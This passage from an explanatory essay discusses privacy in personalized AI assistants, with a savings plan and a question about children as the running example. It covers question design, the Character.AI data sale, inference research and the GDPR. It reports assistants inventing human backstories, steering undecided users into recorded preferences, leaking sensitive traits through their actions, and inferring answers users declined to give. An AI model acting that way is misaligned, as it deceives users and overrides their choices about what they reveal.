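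Defenders of warmth can reply that rapport helps people get what they came for. Oh and colleagues point out that people may hold back useful information from a chatbot that seems impersonal, and a user who is too uncomfortable to mention children will end up with the wrong plan. The DeepMind study is also somewhat reassuring, because people using the memory version did not regret sharing information significantly more than people using the version without it. But five days is a short time for regret to develop, since most of the harm the user in the example fears would come much later.

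This reply is a good defence of patience and courtesy, which don't require the assistant to say anything false, but it does little to justify an invented life story. Oh and colleagues warn that a character who pretends to share a human experience could create undue trust in sensitive areas such as mental health or medical advice, and they tested their own character only on careers. A decision about children is much closer to those sensitive areas. The assistant making the savings plan also doesn't need intimacy, because it only has to know which costs to include.

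If the assistant discloses something before asking, it could share a relevant fact about itself, such as where it will save the answer. This may build less rapport than a touching story, but it helps the user decide whether to reply. As a further safeguard, Akbulut and colleagues suggest letting people see what they have shared and remove anything they would not stand by on reflection.

### How a question can create the preference it records

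An assistant that adapts its questions to a user can change the user's answers. Suppose a user complains that looking after a niece was exhausting. Weeks later, the assistant asks, "Since you'd rather not have children, shall I put that money towards travel?" The user hasn't decided about children but likes the idea of travelling, so they say yes. The assistant saves "does not want children" and leaves children out of later plans. If the user doesn't object, it may treat that as further confirmation.

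A developer could easily miss that an assistant has recorded preferences its users don't have. Suppose the assistant asks each of 100 undecided users a question based on its guess about them. If 40 go along with the guess and 60 say they aren't sure, the assistant records 40 settled preferences that don't exist. All 40 match its guesses, so a developer who compared the guesses with only the definite answers would find no errors.

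Users often go along with a model's suggestions. In the ChatGPT histories, the model ended 43% of turns by proposing a next step or asking for information, and users went along about 43% of the time. The share of conversations where users went along at least once rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards. Karnam and colleagues counted supplying requested information as going along, so these figures show that models increasingly direct conversations, but not that they change what people want. This definition also partly explains why personal data appeared more often in conversations where users had gone along with the model.

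The DeepMind study found weak evidence that memory could add to the problem. In a final task about unusual uses for a household item, people who had used the chatbot with memory accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more than people whose chatbot had no memory. They did not accept more of the impossible suggestions, and the analysis was again exploratory.

A model can also misread a clear statement because of what the user said earlier. Kwok and colleagues gave models identical messages after different conversations and found significant differences in 119 of 832 comparisons. The most common difference was whether the model accepted the user's own account. When a simulated user said they were focusing on work and climbing, Qwen3-32B praised this after one conversation as a smart way to manage their energy. After a more emotional conversation, it called the same explanation a "shield"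 against what the user was really feeling. An assistant might similarly interpret "I'm concentrating on my career" as hiding a wish for children or a decision against them.

Using the same neutral wording for everyone is safer for sensitive questions, whatever the assistant remembers about the user. The assistant could also store each question with its answer, so that it doesn't later treat a yes to a question about travel as a decision about children.

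Developers can measure how adapting a question to the user affects the answers by randomly giving half of users a fixed question and the other half an adapted one. If the assistant's guesses seem much more accurate with adapted questions, the adapted wording is probably producing some of the agreement between guesses and answers. A preference-learning system needs the wording of each question as well as the answer, because answers to differently worded questions may not be comparable.

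### When the company changes hands

Users can only consider the audience they know about when they answer, and that audience can change. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company was seeking to dispose of all or substantially all of its assets. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that an early $10 million bid depended on a court order to transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again. The company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

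Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to stop the sale of the chats, Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. According to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to minors. Some users had talked about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that played therapists or doctors. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address.

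The attorneys general pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. They also said that the deal did not limit what the buyer could do with the data, and that the buyer would not have to follow the old policy or honour deletion requests.

Character.AI disputes this account. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had offered more than $32 million and would continue to run the service. User information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not. The company also said the buyer was committed to maintaining its privacy standards. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December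 2026.

Many users may prefer this outcome to losing their chats, and a buyer that runs the service is less alarming than one that only wants the data. But Constantin reports that the buyer was created on 13 November 2026, so nobody who confided in a character before then could have considered whether to trust it. Likewise, a user who is comfortable with an assistant's current owner can't be sure who will hold an answer about children during a twenty-year plan.

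### What an assistant can truthfully promise

The attorneys general relied on a sentence in a privacy policy. An assistant can make similar promises in conversation, where they sound more personal and perhaps nobody has checked them. Each promise below could seem reasonable to a user but can turn out to be false.

| Promise | How it could prove false |
|---|---|
| "Nobody else will ever see this." | A partner opens the account, a court demands the records, or a new owner takes over. |
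| "I'll use this only for your savings plan." | The assistant's general memory or the company's training data includes the same conversation. |
| "I won't remember this." | The assistant saves no memory, but the conversation stays in the user's history. |
| "You can delete this whenever you like." | The company has already trained a model on it, or the user has already shared the plan. |

No assistant can honestly make the first promise about an answer stored on a company's servers. The second could be true if the developer keeps the answer with the plan and excludes the conversation from general memory and training.

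Default settings matter because many users never change them. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uses people's content for training by default, and that many users don't know they can opt out or don't understand how the option works. Providers can change such settings at any time, so a language model that answers from its training data may describe an old policy or another company's. Whenever the assistant talks about privacy, the software should give it the user's current settings.

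Hadi Nezhad and colleagues built a panel that appeared in a copy of ChatGPT's interface when someone tried to send sensitive information. It offered to disguise the details or open the controls for memory and training. They tried it with ten students. The panel scanned for names, addresses, dates of birth and similar identifiers, so it would not have appeared for "I don't want children". Disguising a name also does little to protect a user whose account already identifies them.

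For an answer like this, the assistant has to explain how it will be stored and used before the user replies. If the description is accurate, the assistant could say, "I'll save your choice with this plan and won't use it in other conversations. This chat stays in your history until you delete it." A user who doesn't like those terms can then ask for both budgets instead of answering.

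## Deciding whether to ask, infer or leave a preference unknown

However carefully an assistant words a sensitive question and protects the answer, some users would prefer that it didn't ask. An assistant that doesn't know whether a user wants children can do one of four things:

- ask about the trait itself ("Do you want children?")
- ask only what the task requires ("Should this plan leave room for the cost of raising children?")
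- infer the answer from what the user has said or done
- go ahead with a default plan that the user can easily change

The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong plan would do, how uncomfortable the question is, and how likely users are to answer it falsely. Developers can rarely measure these precisely, but rough estimates may be enough to rule out some options.

### When a question is worth asking

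In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision is likely to be if the decision-maker learns something first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to AI agents that receive ambiguous requests. Before acting, the agent estimates how likely each answer to a possible question is, and how much better its action would be if it knew the answer. It asks only if:

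value of information > cost of asking

Whether a question is worth asking can therefore depend on how serious a mistake would be. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Dong and colleagues count only the user's time and effort as the cost of asking. A sensitive question also causes discomfort, and false answers make it less informative. A simple version of the rule that allows for both needs four quantities:

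- p, the share of users for whom the default plan is wrong
- L, the cost of a wrong plan to each of those users
- d, the share of those users who would hide their preference if asked
- c, the average cost of asking, including discomfort, across all users

If the assistant says nothing, the average cost is pL. If it asks, the average cost is c + pdL, because users who hide their preference still get the wrong plan. Asking is better if:

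p × (1 − d) × L > c

This assumes that users who are happy with the default answer truthfully, and that the assistant follows the answers it gets.

### The example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary units. Suppose the default plan includes the cost of raising children, which is wrong for 20% of users, and a wrong plan does each of them 10 units of harm. If the assistant says nothing, the average harm per user is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0.

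Asking "Do you want children?" costs an average of 1 in discomfort, and 30% of the users who don't want children deny it:

1 + (0.2 × 0.3 × 10) = 1.6

Asking which plans to keep open costs only 0.3 in discomfort, and 10% of the affected users conceal their wish:

0.3 + (0.2 × 0.1 × 10) = 0.5

| Action | Discomfort | Cost of wrong plans | Total | Total if discomfort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
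| Say nothing and keep the default | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ask whether the user wants children | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Ask which plans to keep open | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both questions are better than silence at the original level of discomfort. If discomfort doubles, asking about the trait becomes the worst option. Even if everyone answered honestly, it would score 2.0, the same as silence. Asking about plans remains the best option, and its discomfort would have to rise sixfold, to 1.8, before silence was equally good.

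A developer who ignored false answers would think that asking about the trait improved on silence by 1.0, when the real improvement is 0.4. An average can also hide who bears the discomfort. If only the users who don't want children mind the question, an average discomfort of 1 across all users means a discomfort of 5 for each of them. A developer who surveyed all users could then conclude that the question was harmless, because four out of five would not mind it.

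### Asking only what the task requires

The question about plans does well partly because the example assumes it causes less discomfort and concealment. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about the limits people set on sharing personal information, gives some indirect support for this assumption. The 169 participants each saw about ten situations, such as someone telling a friend about another person's medical problem. Each situation had nine versions, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. Participants accepted 74% of the versions that were general and anonymous, but 29% of those that were very detailed and identified the person.

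The situations were hypothetical and involved passing information to other people, so they don't show how users would answer an assistant. But they suggest that people mind less when less is revealed. An assistant usually can't make its user anonymous, but it can ask for less detail. When helping a user find a flat, for instance, it can ask whether they need step-free access without asking about a diagnosis.

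Limiting questions to the task has drawbacks. The answer can still reveal the trait, as a request for halal meals would. Discomfort can also add up across questions. If the plan needed five separate questions about housing, savings, insurance, pensions and inheritance, each causing 0.3 in discomfort, the discomfort would total 1.5. Adding the same 0.2 for wrong plans gives 1.7, slightly worse than asking directly whether the user wants children. It is better to ask one question that covers the whole plan than several about the same subject.

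### Defaults that users can correct

The penalty of 2.0 for saying nothing assumes that nobody corrects a wrong plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and learning from any correction. When a small Llama model used REVOIR to answer ambiguous questions, allowing corrections afterwards reduced the number of clarifying questions it asked, and also the combined number of clarifying questions and corrections. None of the other methods in the comparison adapted in this way.

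REVOIR also did well when it couldn't rely on corrections. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. However, software simulated the users in both sets of tests and based its replies on their true wishes, so the results don't cover users who lie or take offence.

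Suppose that 80% of the users with a wrong plan correct it, at a cost of 2 each, and the rest keep it at a cost of 10. These numbers are invented too. The default then costs:

0.2 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.72

That is much better than asking about the trait (1.6) and not much worse than asking which plans to keep open (0.5). If discomfort doubles, the loss from asking about plans rises to 0.8 and the default becomes the best option, as long as correcting the plan is no more uncomfortable than before.

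Decisions can become harder to undo as a plan progresses. A budget takes seconds to recalculate, so the assistant can start with one version that includes child-related costs and one that doesn't, without asking whether the user wants children. Asking becomes worthwhile when the user is about to put down a deposit on a four-bedroom house, because a mistake would be much more expensive. Even then, the assistant only needs to ask whether the user wants a house that size.

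Developers can't assume that a capable model will weigh these drawbacks without help. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well assistants support users' control over their lives. The assistants it evaluated averaged 24% for asking clarifying questions, though the newest models at the time scored 62% to 81%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason.

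### What models can infer about people

Silent inference avoids an awkward question, but in the invented example it would have to be very accurate. If every wrong plan counts as 10 units of harm and guessing causes no discomfort, a guess must be wrong for fewer than 5% of users to do better than asking about plans. Assuming that everyone wants children is wrong for 20%.

Models can infer many facts about people from ordinary text. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model could recover details such as location, income and education from online posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reran that method with GPT-4o, by then an old model, which correctly inferred 88.7% of 700 personal details in a set of artificial user histories.

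In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to a conversation with an assistant. They had a language model play 240 people seeking emotional support, based on profiles from an American health survey, and told it to treat personal details as private. Another model then tried to infer 21 facts about each person. It guessed at 43% of the facts, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

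It guessed whether the person was a parent in 117 of the conversations and was right in 93% of those, or about 45% of all the conversations. It was also right in 93% of the 43 conversations where it guessed sexual orientation, but guessing that everyone was straight might have done about as well.

Inference may become more accurate as an assistant's memory grows. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that combining evidence from several of a person's posts substantially improved predictions. A user who shares little in each conversation could still reveal a lot over a year.

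Real chat histories also show how inference goes wrong. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then asked an older open model to infer each person's country, gender and age group. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

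The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to infer that someone was male from technical topics and young from modern interests. It classified half the women as men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An assistant guessing who wants children could similarly assume that a 32-year-old woman with a partner does. Its guesses would then be least accurate for the people who already have to correct other people's assumptions.

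### Why wishes are harder to infer

Parents often reveal that they have children by mentioning things like school runs and birthday parties, but a person's private wish not to have children may never show in conversation. No study described here measures how well a model can infer that wish, but a Dutch competition to predict births offers a comparison. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the competition, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years.

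The best model based on survey answers achieved an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.59 for the best model based on government records, which covered the whole population. The scores aren't directly comparable because a larger share of the survey respondents had children, but the survey model also did better when both made predictions about the same people.

A simple model that used only people's stated intentions to have children scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey models beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed those intentions from two of the leading models, their predictions became substantially worse. This suggests that other data are a poor substitute for asking people what they intend, though the study didn't test inferring preferences, since births also depend on partners, biology and luck.

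Long conversations may not help an assistant predict personal decisions much better either. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten broad questions about their lives, then three to five questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

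| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview made no reliable difference. Su and colleagues had another model examine 453 of the wrong predictions, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. Where a transcript did contain relevant evidence, following that evidence matched the person's answer 35% of the time, while choosing the most popular answer matched it 48% of the time. The follow-up questions did help GPT-5 identify people's self-reported personality types, so the interviews showed what people were like in general, but this wasn't enough to predict what they would do in a particular situation.

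The sample was small, but the results make an improvement of more than about three percentage points unlikely. The results may not apply to a user who has already discussed having children, because the interviews rarely touched on the situations in the dilemmas. Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which models based on two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers fairly well. Models may therefore be better at predicting someone's stated attitudes than their choices between competing values. Su and colleagues advise against letting a model make such choices for someone without checking first.

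An assistant might instead try to predict whether a user would mind someone else learning a fact about them. Guo and colleagues tested 12 models on a version of this task. Participants had accepted about half of the versions they saw, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 61.9% of the time with no information about the person, and 72.5% after seeing that person's decisions in six other situations. The latter was the best result of any model, but more than one in four predictions were still wrong, so an assistant shouldn't share a sensitive fact just because it predicts that the user won't mind.

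### When a correct inference does harm

An assistant can reveal an inference by acting on it, even without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models memories that pointed to a sensitive trait, such as pregnancy, diabetes or a religion, and asked them to handle routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. A separate model then tried to guess the trait from each reply.

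When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the trait in fewer than 1% of cases, but the reader could still guess it within three attempts in 16% to 25% of cases. These figures count a case if any of five replies gave the trait away, and they subtract the rate of correct guesses when the memories contained no sensitive trait. Requests for pasteurized food and extra legroom, for example, could suggest that a traveller was pregnant. The task never required such requests, so the models revealed the traits by trying to be considerate.

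An assistant could make the same mistake if it writes to an estate agent, copies in the user's partner, and removes school catchment areas from the search. It could avoid this by asking the user which requirements to send, and it wouldn't need to mention the reason for any of them.

### Inference after a refusal

Asking lets users decline to answer, which they can't do when the assistant infers the answer without their knowledge. If a user chooses "prefer not to say" when asked about children and the assistant then searches a year of conversations for clues, it has ignored the refusal. The user may also have less protection than if they had lied, because they can't dispute a conclusion they don't know the assistant has reached.

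Defenders of personalization reply that an assistant can't be helpful without inferring things. If a user mentions hating airports, a good assistant will suggest the train without asking permission to make the inference. People often accept such inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* by Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they were generally more curious than upset.

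But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences were wrong, while others were accurate but seemed to be none of ChatGPT's business. Participants were less comfortable with the platform using inferences about relationships (3.1) than about interests (4.2), and less comfortable still with advertisers or other companies using either. They also distinguished between describing themselves and supplying details for a task, and didn't regard every prompt as permission to build a profile. The sample was small, young and familiar with AI, so people in general may be more or less comfortable.

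The reply is a good argument against banning all inference, but it doesn't justify inferring what a user has just declined to reveal. The user who dislikes airports has given no sign of wanting to keep that private. After a refusal, the assistant should stop looking for the answer and use a default that doesn't depend on it, even if it could guess accurately.

### Showing inferences so that users can correct them

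For topics a user hasn't declined to discuss, one compromise is for the assistant to show the user an inference before using it. Monteiro and colleagues suggest displaying each new inference with the messages that led to it, so that users can accept or reject it. The evidence may be short enough for users to check. Khan and colleagues built a system that links each guess about a person to particular posts. For a typical Reddit user, it cited about 3% of their posts. Human reviewers judged that the cited posts supported the guess in 85% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen posts.

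Showing a user an inference about a sensitive trait can be worse than asking. "It looks as though you don't want children" is more intrusive than a neutral question, and an undecided user might go along with it. Describing the effect on the plan is safer: "This budget has no child-related costs. Would you like to add them or compare both versions?" But this is almost the same as asking which plans to keep open, so the inference saves the user little effort.

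Users also need to be able to change or remove inferences later. Monteiro and colleagues recommend separate controls for correcting inferences that are wrong, restricting the use of those that are accurate but private, and expiring those that applied only temporarily. A single switch for all personalization would force users to give up harmless conveniences, such as train suggestions, to remove one inference about their family plans.

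Deleting a conclusion isn't enough if the assistant keeps the messages that led to it, because it can draw the same conclusion again. Khan and colleagues found that removing the cited posts made correct guesses much less likely than removing the same number of random posts, but they warn that the same clue may appear in many places. The assistant should therefore keep a record that the user has told it not to infer their family plans. That record shows the topic is sensitive, but it reveals less than the deleted conclusion did.

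### Inferred traits in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data that reveal certain traits, including health, religious beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organizations may process such data only with explicit consent or on another ground listed in the regulation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to information that reveals a trait indirectly. The case concerned declarations of interests published online by a Lithuanian authority, which could reveal someone's sexual orientation by naming their partner.

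The rules can therefore apply to a developer even if a user never stated a protected trait. A wish not to have children isn't on the GDPR's list, but information about it could be covered if it also revealed a listed trait, such as a medical condition. The Lithuanian ruling didn't address that question.

The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, to have personal data erased. These rights are harder to apply to an assistant's guess about what someone wants, because no outside record can show whether the guess is accurate. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argue that privacy law overlooks the risks of inferred data. Whatever the law requires, a developer could accept the user's own account and correct or delete the guess without asking for proof.
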